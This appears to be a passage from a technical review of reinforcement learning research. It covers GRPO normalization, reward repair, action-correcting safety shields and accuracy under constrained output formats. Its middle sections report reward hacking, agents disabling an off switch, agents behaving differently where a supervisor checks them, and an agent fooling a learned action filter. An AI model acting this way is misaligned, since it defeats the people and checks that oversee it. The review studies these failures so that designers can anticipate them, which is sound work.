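Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, start from the same formula and defend dividing by the standard deviation. They prove that the curvature of a prompt's success probability, meaning how quickly its gradient can change, is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. Larger steps are safe where the curvature is low, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the steps larger on those prompts. On this reading, the division changes how fast training proceeds rather than what training optimizes.

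Their proof of faster convergence assumes one correct answer per prompt, a simplified policy with fixed features, exact gradients, and updates on one prompt that don't affect any other. The last assumption also removes the competition between prompts that would make the changed objective matter. In their measurements, the gradients of different prompts were nearly unrelated at the start of training but became more related as it continued. Even under these assumptions, the guarantee improves on plain training only if the standard deviation of the rewards averages less than 0.4, which is the value for a prompt solved 20% or 80% of the time.

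Dividing rewards by each prompt's standard deviation helped in some experiments. After 300 steps, it had raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's training accuracy on grade-school mathematics by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, but the gap then narrowed. It made no clear difference for a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems.

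Ge and colleagues also propose a variant that samples prompts in proportion to their standard deviation. On average, this cancels the division by the standard deviation, so the expected update points in the same direction as the gradient of the plain success probability. The variant performed slightly better in the 7B experiment. It is probably the best answer to the worry about the objective, because it keeps the adaptive step without changing the weights on the prompts.

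### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

So far, each answer's reward has depended on that answer alone. Some developers also reward an answer for differing from the others in its group, to keep the model's output varied. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the mean is then no longer harmless. In a group of two, both answers get the same bonus for being different, so subtracting the mean removes it. A bonus based on pairs of answers keeps a third of its proper weight in groups of four, and less than half in groups of any size.

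To measure what the division adds, they used prompts with four possible answers, worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. The policy that earns the most reward picks the best answer about 54% of the time. The table shows how often the model should pick the best answer once training settles, and how often a 9-billion-parameter model did.

| Group size | Mean subtracted only | Divided as well | Trained model, divided |
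|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| 6 | 0.813 | 0.814 | not tested |
| 8 | 0.792 | 0.713 | 0.717 |

The division moved the end point by up to 0.19 in groups of four and by almost nothing in groups of six. The shift was toward the true optimum here, but that isn't a general rule. When the same model learned to reproduce the spread of answers in international opinion surveys, dividing raised the error slightly in groups of four, from 0.181 to 0.207.

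Subtracting the mean did more damage. With groups of two, training with GRPO raised the survey error from 0.20 to 0.49, because the model gave the majority answer almost every time. A corrected method, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08.

Common measurements, such as the quality of a single response, can miss this failure. In a test of open-ended writing with groups of two, GRPO raised that quality score from 7.58 to 9.04 but reduced the number of distinct answers out of ten from 4.33 to 2.65. The corrected method scored lower on quality, at 8.51, but produced 4.56 distinct answers.

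### Repairing a reward function from feedback

In these cases the reward changes as a side effect. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, set out to change it. Their method keeps a reward function that a person wrote and adds a learned correction $g$. In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's behavior and a reference policy's, and refits $g$ with three aims:

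- The corrected reward should predict the preferences under the Bradley-Terry model.
- Where the original reward already ranked a pair correctly, $g$ should stay near zero.
- Where it ranked a pair wrongly, $g$ should stay near zero on the preferred behavior, so that the correction mostly lowers the reward of the worse one.

The last two aims favor small changes to the original reward, which makes the method close to a projection. The method weakens these aims over the rounds, in case the original reward needs larger changes. The researchers tested it on four tasks in which agents are known to exploit the reward.

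| Task | Flaw in the reward | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health |
| Highway traffic | Counts average speed | Self-driving cars block the on-ramp |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Visits a sprinkler that makes them look watered |

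On all four tasks, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and ended up better than the reference policy. It usually needed fewer preferences than the alternatives. These results are averages over three runs.

On the insulin task, performance eventually fell when a policy trained on the repaired reward for longer than the repair process had, which suggests that some exploitable errors remained. The strongest guarantee covers an untested version with extra exploration. For the tested version, the researchers prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, provided the preferences contain no errors. The experiments used preferences simulated from the true reward with the Bradley-Terry model, so they included no real cycles and no overlooked differences of the kind that Xing describes.

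### Suppressing the reward in selected places

A smaller repair lowers the reward only near behavior that someone has flagged. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to a reward model learned from demonstrations. The model gives a high reward to states that resemble the demonstrated ones, but it sometimes rewards unrelated states too. The method searches for such states, checks them against a rule, and places a patch on each confirmed case:

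$$r_{\text{new}}(s) = \text{clip}\big(r_0(s) - \lambda S(s)\big).$$

Here $r_0$ is the original reward and $S$ is the combined strength of the patches, which fades with distance in the model's internal representation. Clipping keeps the result between zero and a maximum. Before accepting a patch, the method checks that it doesn't lower the reward on demonstrated behavior. Each patch includes the finding it is based on, so a developer can trace a lowered reward to its cause.

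In five simulated movement tasks, the patches flagged states outside the range of the demonstrations. Average returns rose in three tasks and barely changed in the other two. The largest gain was in Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where the average return rose from 3,974 to 4,816. The smaller gains are uncertain because each task had five runs and results differed widely between runs.

Patches can also add rules that the demonstrations never followed. In a corridor with eight simulated walking robots, a rule to keep apart cut collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot. At equal collision rates, the patched robots completed more of their task than robots penalized each time they broke the rule. Such a penalty is similar to one given to an agent for triggering a shield.

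The method worked much worse when the rules conflicted with the task. In a version of Ant that gives 10 points for each checkpoint reached, the researchers added limits on speed, tilt and hip movement that the demonstrations often exceeded.

| Method | Return | Broke at least one rule |
|---|---|---|
| No patches | 2.89 | 88.4% |
| Patches | 5.22 | 80.2% |
| Strict penalty at every step | 0.20 | 1.9% |
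| Gradual penalty at every step | 1.72 | 1.6% |

The patches nearly doubled the return, but most of the violations remained. A patch can lower the learned reward only as far as zero, and the robot still earns its points for checkpoints reached while breaking the rules. The strict penalty almost eliminated violations, but largely because the robot hardly moved. Most of these runs stopped about halfway through the planned training, so the figures are preliminary. Still, they show that a higher return after a repair is poor evidence that the flagged behavior has stopped.

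## Proofs and tests about agents whose actions are corrected

A shield changes an agent's action rather than its reward function, so during learning, the action the agent chooses can differ from the one it takes. Some learning algorithms then behave as if the shield didn't exist, and others find ways around it.

### How a shield changes the agent's world

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a transition rule $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. In this model, the environment carries out whatever action the policy selects, which is no longer guaranteed when a shield can correct that action.

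*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts shields by how they alter the action. All of them rely on a check $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if it can verify that the action is safe and 0 otherwise. The check never passes an unsafe action, but it may reject a safe one.

- Masking removes the unverified actions before the policy chooses.
- Replacement swaps an unverified choice for a safe action, which may be random or a fixed fallback.
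- Projection swaps an unverified choice for the closest safe action.

Suppose a policy goes left with probability 0.2, straight with 0.3 and right with 0.5, and going right is unsafe.

| Repair | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Masking | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Replacement with "left" as the fallback | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
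| Projection | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

Masking preserves the ratio between the probabilities of left and straight, as it does for tokens. Projection moves all of the unsafe action's probability to the safe action next to it.

For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose a form of masking that scales the whole range of actions down to the safe range. If a motor accepts torques from −2 to 2 and only those from −1 to 1 are safe, a choice of 1.3 becomes 0.65. But a choice of 0.8, which was already safe, becomes 0.4, so this repair isn't a projection.

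Replacement gives the agent a different decision process to learn. If $\pi_r(\tilde a \mid s)$ is the probability that the shield substitutes the safe action $\tilde a$, the new transition rule is

$$T_\varphi(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} T(s,a,s') & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=1, \\ \sum_{\tilde a} \pi_r(\tilde a \mid s)\, T(s,\tilde a,s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The reward changes in the same way. The second line doesn't depend on $a$, so all unsafe actions in a state have the same consequences. This is the action aliasing described in the introduction.

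### What a shield can guarantee

Masking is a pre-shield, which gives the policy a list of allowed choices. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, gives the agent such a list at every step of training. Replacement and projection are post-shields, which change a choice after the policy makes it.

A classical shield blocks every action after which the agent might be unable to avoid a bad state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains that this guarantees that the agent never reaches a bad state and that the shield never interferes with a policy that was already safe.

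They prove that no shield can have both guarantees when the rule allows some risk. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms at random, with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and a risky one that always ends badly, and the rule allows a bad ending at most half the time. A policy that takes the risky action in only one of the rooms obeys the rule, whichever room it is. To avoid interfering with any such policy, the shield must allow the risky action in both rooms. But then it also allows a policy that takes the risky action in both rooms, which always ends badly.

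A common compromise is a shield that blocks an action if its risk is more than a set multiple of the safest available action's risk. This can allow two moderately risky actions in a row whose combined risk exceeds the overall limit. Heck and colleagues also build shields that always respect the limit and become more permissive as they process more recorded histories, but even these must block some safe policies.

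### The policy as written and the behavior as executed

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the Markov decision process with $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the environment executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. They call $\pi$ the virtual policy and the resulting behavior the empirical policy. The framework covers damaged motors and, because the correction may depend on the whole policy, a supervisor who inspects a policy before letting it act.

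Without corrections, several definitions of the best policy are equivalent. Langlois and Everitt show that corrections make them differ. Reward maximization picks the policy that actually earns the most. The other three definitions use action values, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from executing $a$ in $s$ and then continuing:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[N(s')\big].$$

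The policy picks the action with the highest $Q$ in each state. The definitions differ in $N(s')$, the value they give to the next state:

- Bellman optimality, the basis of Q-learning, uses the best next action, $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$.
- The virtual policy value averages $Q(s',a')$ over the actions that the policy would choose.
- The empirical policy value averages $Q(s',a')$ over the actions that the environment would execute.

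The correction $P_A$ doesn't appear in the first two formulas, so their solutions are the best policies for a world without corrections, even if the agent trains with corrections in place. With the empirical policy value, the agent accounts for corrections at later steps but picks its current action as though the environment will execute it.

For example, a delivery robot chooses between two roads. The long road earns 4. If the robot takes the short road, it then chooses to drive fast, which earns 10, or slowly, which earns 6. However, a shield replaces "fast" with "stop", which earns 0. Ignoring discounting, the four objectives lead to the following behavior.

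| Objective | Road | Choice on the short road | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | Short | Fast | 0 |
| Virtual policy value | Short | Fast | 0 |
| Empirical policy value | Long | Fast, if it ever went there | 4 |
| Reward maximization | Short | Slow | 6 |

A robot that uses the empirical policy value avoids the short road because it correctly predicts that the shield would stop it there. It misses the better plan of driving slowly because it would still choose "fast" once on the short road.

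Langlois and Everitt describe two ways an agent can get around corrections. It can move to states where corrections are weaker, for example by hiding from a supervisor, or it can shape its policy so that the correction isn't triggered. Reward maximization gives the agent an incentive to do both. The empirical policy value gives it an incentive only to move to other states, and the remaining two objectives give it an incentive to do neither. As evidence that this happens in practice, they cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned action filter.

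They also prove that Q-learning and a virtual version of Sarsa, a related algorithm, converge to the policies that ignore corrections. The proofs require the agent to keep executing every action in every state, which a strict shield prevents. If the shield always stops the robot from driving fast, the robot never receives the reward of 10, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Empirical Sarsa, which uses the executed next action, also needs its objective to have a solution, which doesn't always exist. In the paper's counterexample, a supervisor overrides an action only if the policy always chooses it. The action is then worth −0.8, less than the alternative's value of 2. If the policy sometimes does something else, the action is worth more than 2, so no policy can be the best response to its own values.

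### Whisky and the off switch

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in two small grid worlds. In Whisky-Gold, a bottle of whisky lies on the agent's path to a goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but from then on a random action, usually one that leads away from the goal, replaces the agent's choice 90% of the time. In Off-Switch, a supervisor may permanently stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch.

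They compared Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa with an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the policy and favors those that raise its total reward.

| Method | Drinks the whisky | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | No | Yes |

The main text reports 15 runs per method and 100 million training steps, while the appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million steps. According to the appendix, all runs of a method ended with the same behavior. Virtual Sarsa in Off-Switch gave the least stable result, with individual runs switching between strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute the switching to a fixed learning rate.

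Q-learning values the states after the whisky as though the agent could still carry out its best action there, so it treats the whisky as reward with no downside. For the same reason, it doesn't count interruptions as a loss, so it doesn't disable the off switch. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy count the losses from drunken stumbling and from interruptions, so they avoid both.

The agent should leave both the whisky and the off switch alone, but each method got exactly one of these right. A designer wants the agent to anticipate damage to itself but not to resist its supervisor. Damage and supervision both change the executed action, so an algorithm that treats all such changes alike can't meet both goals.

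Langlois and Everitt suggest fixing this by treating the effects of whisky as part of the environment. If the learner recorded the action it chose instead of the random one that followed, Q-learning would learn that its choices stop working after the whisky, and would avoid it. The supervisor's interruptions could still count as corrections. For this to work, the correction must depend only on the policy's choice in the current state.

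### Recording the chosen or the executed action

Suppose the delivery robot chooses "fast" and the shield makes it stop. If the robot records the action it chose, it learns that "fast" earns 0 and switches to driving slowly, which earns 6. If it records the executed action instead, it learns only that "stop" earns 0, so a simple Q-learner that started with a high estimate for "fast" would keep choosing it forever.

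*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, the part of an agent that estimates values, on the executed action, because otherwise it credits outcomes to actions that were never executed. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a critic trained this way estimates the value of the filtered behavior. If the shield that corrects actions never changes, training on the chosen action also gives correct values, but for an altered process in which the shield is part of the environment.

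*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with a perfect filter, the best filtered policy earns as much reward as the best safe policy. A perfect filter never changes a safe action and always replaces an unsafe one with a safe one. Every safe policy therefore passes through the filter unchanged, and every other policy behaves like some safe policy after filtering.

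In two simulated driving tasks with five runs each, a filter that simulated the consequences of each action prevented all violations during training, and the final rewards matched or exceeded those of unfiltered training. The guarantee covers only the executed behavior, so a policy that proposes dangerous actions counts as just as good if the filter always turns them into the best safe ones.

A policy has no such guarantee if it was trained without the filter and a developer adds the filter later. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the fallback actions may be safe but perform poorly. Oh and colleagues describe earlier reports of policies that repeatedly attempt unsafe actions and trigger the filter each time.

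Krasowski and colleagues compared four kinds of training record on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five algorithms and ten runs of each. The records contained the chosen action, the chosen action with a penalty for each correction, the executed action, or both the chosen action with the penalty and the executed action. On the quadrotor, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections on average. Recording the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, probably because replacement moves the action further from what the policy would have chosen.

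The effect can persist after training. On the pendulum, the algorithm PPO with discrete actions and projection still needed corrections in 28% of steps after training on executed actions, compared with 3% after training on chosen actions and none with the penalty, although the results varied widely between episodes. PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy, and executed actions violate that assumption. *FAITH* (2026) instead gives PPO the chosen action and the rewards from filtered runs, which lets the policy adapt to the filter without a safety term in the reward.

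An agent can also use both pieces of information without learning from its overridden choices. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone that flies through traffic while a supervisor sometimes takes over the steering. They excluded the overridden steps from the part of the update that makes choices more or less likely. Three new designs also received the drone's last proposed action and a flag showing whether the supervisor had replaced it.

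In 15% of matched pairs of flights, overriding a standard policy led to a collision after the drone regained control. The new designs reduced this to 4–6%. They also processed the override information in separate parts of the network, so the override flag may not explain the whole improvement.

### Whether a visible flaw is better

In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, the reward-maximizing method learned to behave differently where a supervisor checked it. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not, and they received less reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two methods may still be preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

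The delivery robot example supports part of this argument. A learner that ignores the shield chooses "fast" on every trip, and the shield stops it every time, so the log shows that the reward function rewards speed too much. The reward maximizer drives slowly and never triggers the shield, so nobody notices the flaw. But driving slowly on the short road is also the best safe behavior. If a shield covers every dangerous action and stays in place, ignoring it only reduces reward. The argument is much stronger if checks cover only some situations, because an empty log may then mean that the policy has learned to behave well only where it is checked.

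When an agent's actions are corrected, its score reflects a flaw only if the corrections lower the score. In the driving tasks of Oh and colleagues, filtered policies scored at least as well as unfiltered ones, so researchers couldn't tell from the scores how often the filter changed an action. They could count the changes by logging the proposed actions, but some would be false alarms, because imperfect checks also block safe actions.

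A learner that ignores its shield still has the flaw that the shield corrects, although the flaw stays visible. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) says that once the agent has learned an optimal policy, a developer may discard the shield or keep it as a monitor. Without the shield, a robot that had ignored it would immediately drive fast, while one that had adapted to it would keep driving slowly, at least until further training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) instead evaluates the policy and filter together, which is reasonable only if the filter stays on.

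The argument also rests on a few simple algorithms. Langlois and Everitt ran another test with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and a correction that favored the actions the policy was least likely to choose. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy put most of its probability on the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, split its choices almost evenly between the two better actions and averaged −0.54. They leave a precise account of REINFORCE's behavior to future work. PPO and GRPO are also policy-gradient methods, so the proofs about Q-learning don't show whether their flaws would stay visible.

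## Experiments on accuracy under enforced output formats

The no-harm theorem for masking assumes that the prompt and the reasoning are held fixed and that an answer that doesn't parse is scored as wrong. Experiments since 2024 have differed on all three points, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

### The 2024 dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that language models reason less accurately when they have to answer in a structured format such as JSON. Accuracy fell on multi-step tasks such as GSM8K (grade-school math word problems) and Last Letter (joining the last letters of four names). The company dottxt, which develops software for constrained decoding, replied the same year that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained settings differed in more than the constraint.

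An earlier paper from the group behind the no-harm theorem, *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to the complaint. They found mistakes in the 2024 prompts. Two versions of a task about tracking swapped objects listed seven answer choices but told the model to pick one of four. Some of the worked examples for that task were unrelated sentences such as "The Norwegian man was boring", with the answer "race".

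The method of extracting answers also affected measured accuracy. With these prompts, Llama 3 8B solved 48.9% of the GSM8K problems when it reasoned and answered inside masked JSON. In plain text it scored 66.2% when a program searched for a phrase like "answer is", and 74.7% when a second model read the answer from the same text. The gap between JSON and plain text was therefore about 17 or 26 points, depending on the extraction method.

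The effect of masking also depends on the kind of model. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested 11 models and found that masking often helped base models, which are trained only to continue text. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, often got worse at text-generation tasks but held steady on classification. Schall and de Melo attribute the decline to masks that force a model away from its usual phrasing and into wording to which it assigns low probability. Extra worked examples also helped masked models more than unmasked ones, so a prompt with few examples probably exaggerates the loss.

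### Separating the prompt from the mask

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured separately how accuracy changes when a prompt asks for a format and when a mask also enforces it. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The models answered in free text, JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and correct answers counted even if the output broke the format.

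Accuracy averaged 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt specified a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it without the mask. Describing the schema or adding worked examples didn't bring accuracy back to the free-text level.

The format request seems to lower accuracy by changing how much the model writes. In 71% of the pairs, the formatted output was shorter than the free one. Right answers became wrong most often, more than 40% of the time, where the length changed most in either direction. This pattern was almost the same with and without the mask.

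Reddy and colleagues ran a very similar comparison on MATH-500 and blamed the mask. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model size | Free text | JSON requested | JSON requested and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 |
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 |
| 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 |
| 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 |
| 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 |
| 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 |

The mask lowered these models' accuracy by about 20 points on average. Lee and colleagues' figures imply a drop of about 4 points on the same benchmark in JSON. Neither comparison penalizes unmasked answers for broken JSON, so scoring doesn't explain the difference.

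A better explanation is that the mask prevents a model from writing out its solution before the JSON. When a prompt asked for JSON but nothing enforced it, Nguyen and colleagues found outputs in which the model wrote a complete solution in ordinary text and added the JSON at the end. Reddy and colleagues also report how often an unmasked answer was both right and valid, which for the 14B model was 47.0%. About 24 points of that model's unmasked accuracy therefore came from outputs that broke the schema, and the mask lowered its accuracy by 23 points. For all six models, these two figures differ by no more than 4 points. This suggests that the mask lowered accuracy mostly by preventing solutions the models would have written outside the schema. The models were also older than those Lee and colleagues used, which may have made them worse at reasoning inside JSON.

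### Whether a right answer has to parse

Strict scoring requires an answer to be right and to fit the schema, while lenient scoring accepts a right answer in any form. The choice between them can change whether enforcing a format appears to help or hurt accuracy, even on the same set of outputs.

| Model and task | Scoring | JSON or other format requested | Masked as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, three benchmarks | Lenient | 64.2 | 61.0 |
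| | Strict | at most 39.3 | at least 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MATH-500 | Lenient | 70.8 | 47.6 |
| | Strict | 47.0 | 47.6 |
| Three models under 2B, simple arithmetic | Lenient | 32.2 | 5.3 |
| | Strict | 3.3 | 5.3 |

The first pair of rows comes from Lee and colleagues, who don't report a strict score, but their figures give bounds on it. Without a mask, only 39.3% of OLMo's outputs were valid, so at most 39.3% were both right and valid. With a mask, 61.0% were right and 91.2% were valid, so at least 52.2% were both. The second pair comes from Reddy and colleagues, and the third from *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), which measures how output formats affect models small enough to run on a phone or laptop.

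In all three cases, the mask lowers accuracy under lenient scoring and raises it under strict scoring. Strict scoring is right for software that discards anything it can't parse. Lenient scoring is more accurate if a person or a second model can recover the answer from a broken output.

Lenient scoring has its own errors. When Lee and colleagues extracted MATH-500 answers with fixed rules, the average loss from formatting was 10.1 points. When a language model compared the answers instead, the loss was 6.6 points. About a third of the apparent loss came from correct answers that the rules failed to match, such as "10%" where the answer key had "10".

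The no-harm theorem uses strict scoring, so it should be compared with the strict rows, which are consistent with it. In another strictly scored result, however, accuracy was lower with the mask. On GSM8K, the 14B model of Reddy and colleagues scored 91.1% when the prompt asked for JSON and 86.4% with the mask. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the mask covered the model's solution steps as well as its answer.

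### Matching the prompt and the format

Nguyen and colleagues tested their theorem on ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters. Each comparison used strict scoring and changed only the mask, keeping the prompt and expected format the same. The largest gain was on GSM8K in JSON, where Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 0% to 86.7%. This gain came from valid formatting, since only 0.2% of the model's unmasked outputs parsed. The model could already solve most of the problems, scoring 82.9% without a mask when it could reason in plain text before a short JSON answer.

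Nguyen and colleagues ran a more informative test that separates a mask on the format from a limit on the answer itself. They made 40 comparisons between no mask and a format mask on Last Letter and a harder version with eight names. The format mask never lowered average accuracy, and in many cases it changed nothing. When Llama 3 8B could reason freely before the JSON, its accuracy was 53.6% both with and without the mask.

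Requiring the answer to have exactly four letters then raised that figure to 71.0%. In one case, a model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the requirement corrected this to "oyaa". Such corrections depend on knowing the answer's length in advance. The requirement also makes wrong answers harder to spot, because they can no longer have the wrong number of letters.

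Similar limits can lower accuracy. When Reddy and colleagues changed a GSM8K schema to require an integer answer instead of a string, a 3B model's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 63.0%, even though every answer in the benchmark is a number. The integer schema forbids the quotation marks that the string schema requires, so the two accept different texts and the theorem doesn't predict which will do better.

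The theorem also doesn't help with choosing a format. Llama 3 8B scored 1.8% on Last Letter when it reasoned inside masked JSON, and 53.6% when it reasoned freely and then wrote JSON. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the prompt and the output format, which agrees with Lee and colleagues. They also used masking to force each response to begin with "Let's think step by step". This usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 6.6 points on problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics contest.

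In some tasks the format is part of the answer, so a mask can prevent more errors. A function call with a malformed argument, for example, fails regardless of what the model meant. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) tests models that fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. On a function-calling benchmark, constraints raised the accuracy of Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model chose its most likely tokens, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled at random.

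For code, enforcing a format can instead reduce accuracy. In practical programming languages, a mask often has to either let some invalid programs through or reject some valid ones. *Language Models Need Some Space* (2026) reports that masks which reject too many valid programs can make the code significantly less likely to do what the user asked. The theorem's main assumption fails here because the correct program may be outside the set the mask allows.

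### Wrong answers that fit the schema

A developer can't tell from accuracy alone whether the remaining errors are visible. Ray therefore counts outputs that satisfy the schema but are wrong. In the main test, Ray ran three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on five kinds of generated problem, including arithmetic, true-or-false logic and tracking who holds an object. The schema had room for an answer but not for reasoning. Ray also tested a 3B model on these problems, and a 1.5B model on 200 requests to schedule a meeting.

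| Test | Output | Valid | Right | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models under 2B | JSON requested | 61.5% | 19.7% | 49.5% |
| | Masked | 100% | 11.0% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | JSON requested | 82.6% | 39.0% | 43.6% |
| | Masked | 98.9% | 23.7% | 75.2% |
| Calendar requests | JSON requested | 100% | 91.5% | 8.5% |
| | Masked | 100% | 48.0% | 52.0% |

In the first test, a monitor that tracks only parsing failures would make the mask look like a complete fix. Software that retries or asks for help after such a failure would have done so in 38.5% of cases without the mask and in almost none with it. Accuracy rose rather than fell for one of the three models, SmolLM2, because it was poor at producing JSON without the mask.

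The calendar errors are the most worrying in practice. In 102 of the 104 failures under the mask, only the meeting length was wrong. One request for 30 minutes became a valid entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept.

This result is hard to reconcile with the no-harm theorem. Every unmasked output already satisfied the schema, so a mask that matched the schema exactly would have allowed them all, and the correct ones would have been at least as likely as before. Something else must have changed. The prompts may have differed, or the decoder may have enforced more than the schema did, such as a fixed order of fields. In Ray's other tests, SmolLM2's accuracy differed between two decoding programs, so the software can matter. The 43.5-point loss is good evidence that a constrained system can fail without any visible sign, but it only weakly supports the claim that masking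 itself was the cause.

Larger models can make the same kind of error. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model, to solve MATH-500 problems in XML under a mask. Its accuracy was 59 points lower than in free text. It sometimes wrote filler such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" inside valid tags instead of an answer.

### Reasoning first and formatting second

If formats lower accuracy by crowding out reasoning, letting the model reason before the format applies should help. Lee and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one, the model answered freely in a first call and rewrote the answer in the format in a second. In the other, they used a single call with thinking turned on, so the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before producing its visible output.

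Using two calls significantly improved 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened 2, while thinking improved 43 and worsened 11. Part of the gain from thinking is unrelated to format, since thinking also raised Qwen3 32B's free-text score on MATH-500 from 84.4% to 93.7%. But with thinking, formatted and free-text answers differed very little in accuracy on that benchmark. Fewer than 3% of the sentences in the scratchpads mentioned the format, so the format request apparently didn't disturb the reasoning in them.

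Reddy and colleagues proposed a version of the two-call method called draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes a free draft, then a second pass generates the masked output conditioned on that draft. On GSM8K, this raised a 1B model's strict accuracy from 15.24% to 39.04% and a 14B model's from 86.43% to 95.15%. The draft makes the required tokens more probable. On MATH-500, the 1B model's feasible mass (the probability it gave to allowed tokens) rose from 0.46 to 0.82.

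The second pass mostly copies the draft, but imperfectly. It kept 73% to 84% of the correct drafts and fixed at most 3.3% of the wrong ones. For the 14B model on MATH-500, 76.0% of the drafts were correct but only 58.6% of the final outputs were, which was still better than the 47.6% with a mask alone.

Drafting also gives the model more tokens to write with, which explains part of the gain. With the usual limits, drafting raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 15.0% to 38.2%. When both methods were limited to 600 tokens in total, accuracy rose only from 14.0% to 17.4%. Drafting also improved accuracy for two other models under a 900-token limit, but developers with tight token limits are unlikely to see gains as large as those under the usual limits.

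*Thinking Before Constraining* gets a similar effect with one call. The model reasons without a mask until it tries to end its response. The decoder then turns the mask on, and the model writes a short JSON answer, which adds 5 to 20 tokens. With the 2024 prompts, Llama 3 8B reached 77.9% on GSM8K, compared with 48.9% when it reasoned inside masked JSON. A variant that also turned the mask on at the first opening brace sometimes cut the reasoning short, and its GSM8K accuracy was more than 30% lower.

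Applying the mask late may still lower accuracy sometimes. Reddy and colleagues tested a 1.5B reasoning model that scored 63.2% on MATH-500 in free text. When they applied the mask only to its final answer, its score fell to 51.2%. Their own method scored 62.6%, but it used a different model for the second pass, so its advantage over late masking may reflect which model was better at writing JSON.

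A simpler fix is to put a reasoning field before the answer in the schema. In a trial by Ray with four models, a masked schema with only an answer field gave 26.8% accuracy. Adding a field for a short rationale raised this to 36.5%, and solving the problem before formatting the answer raised it to 40.7%. The trial had only 20 examples per kind of problem, so the ranking is tentative.

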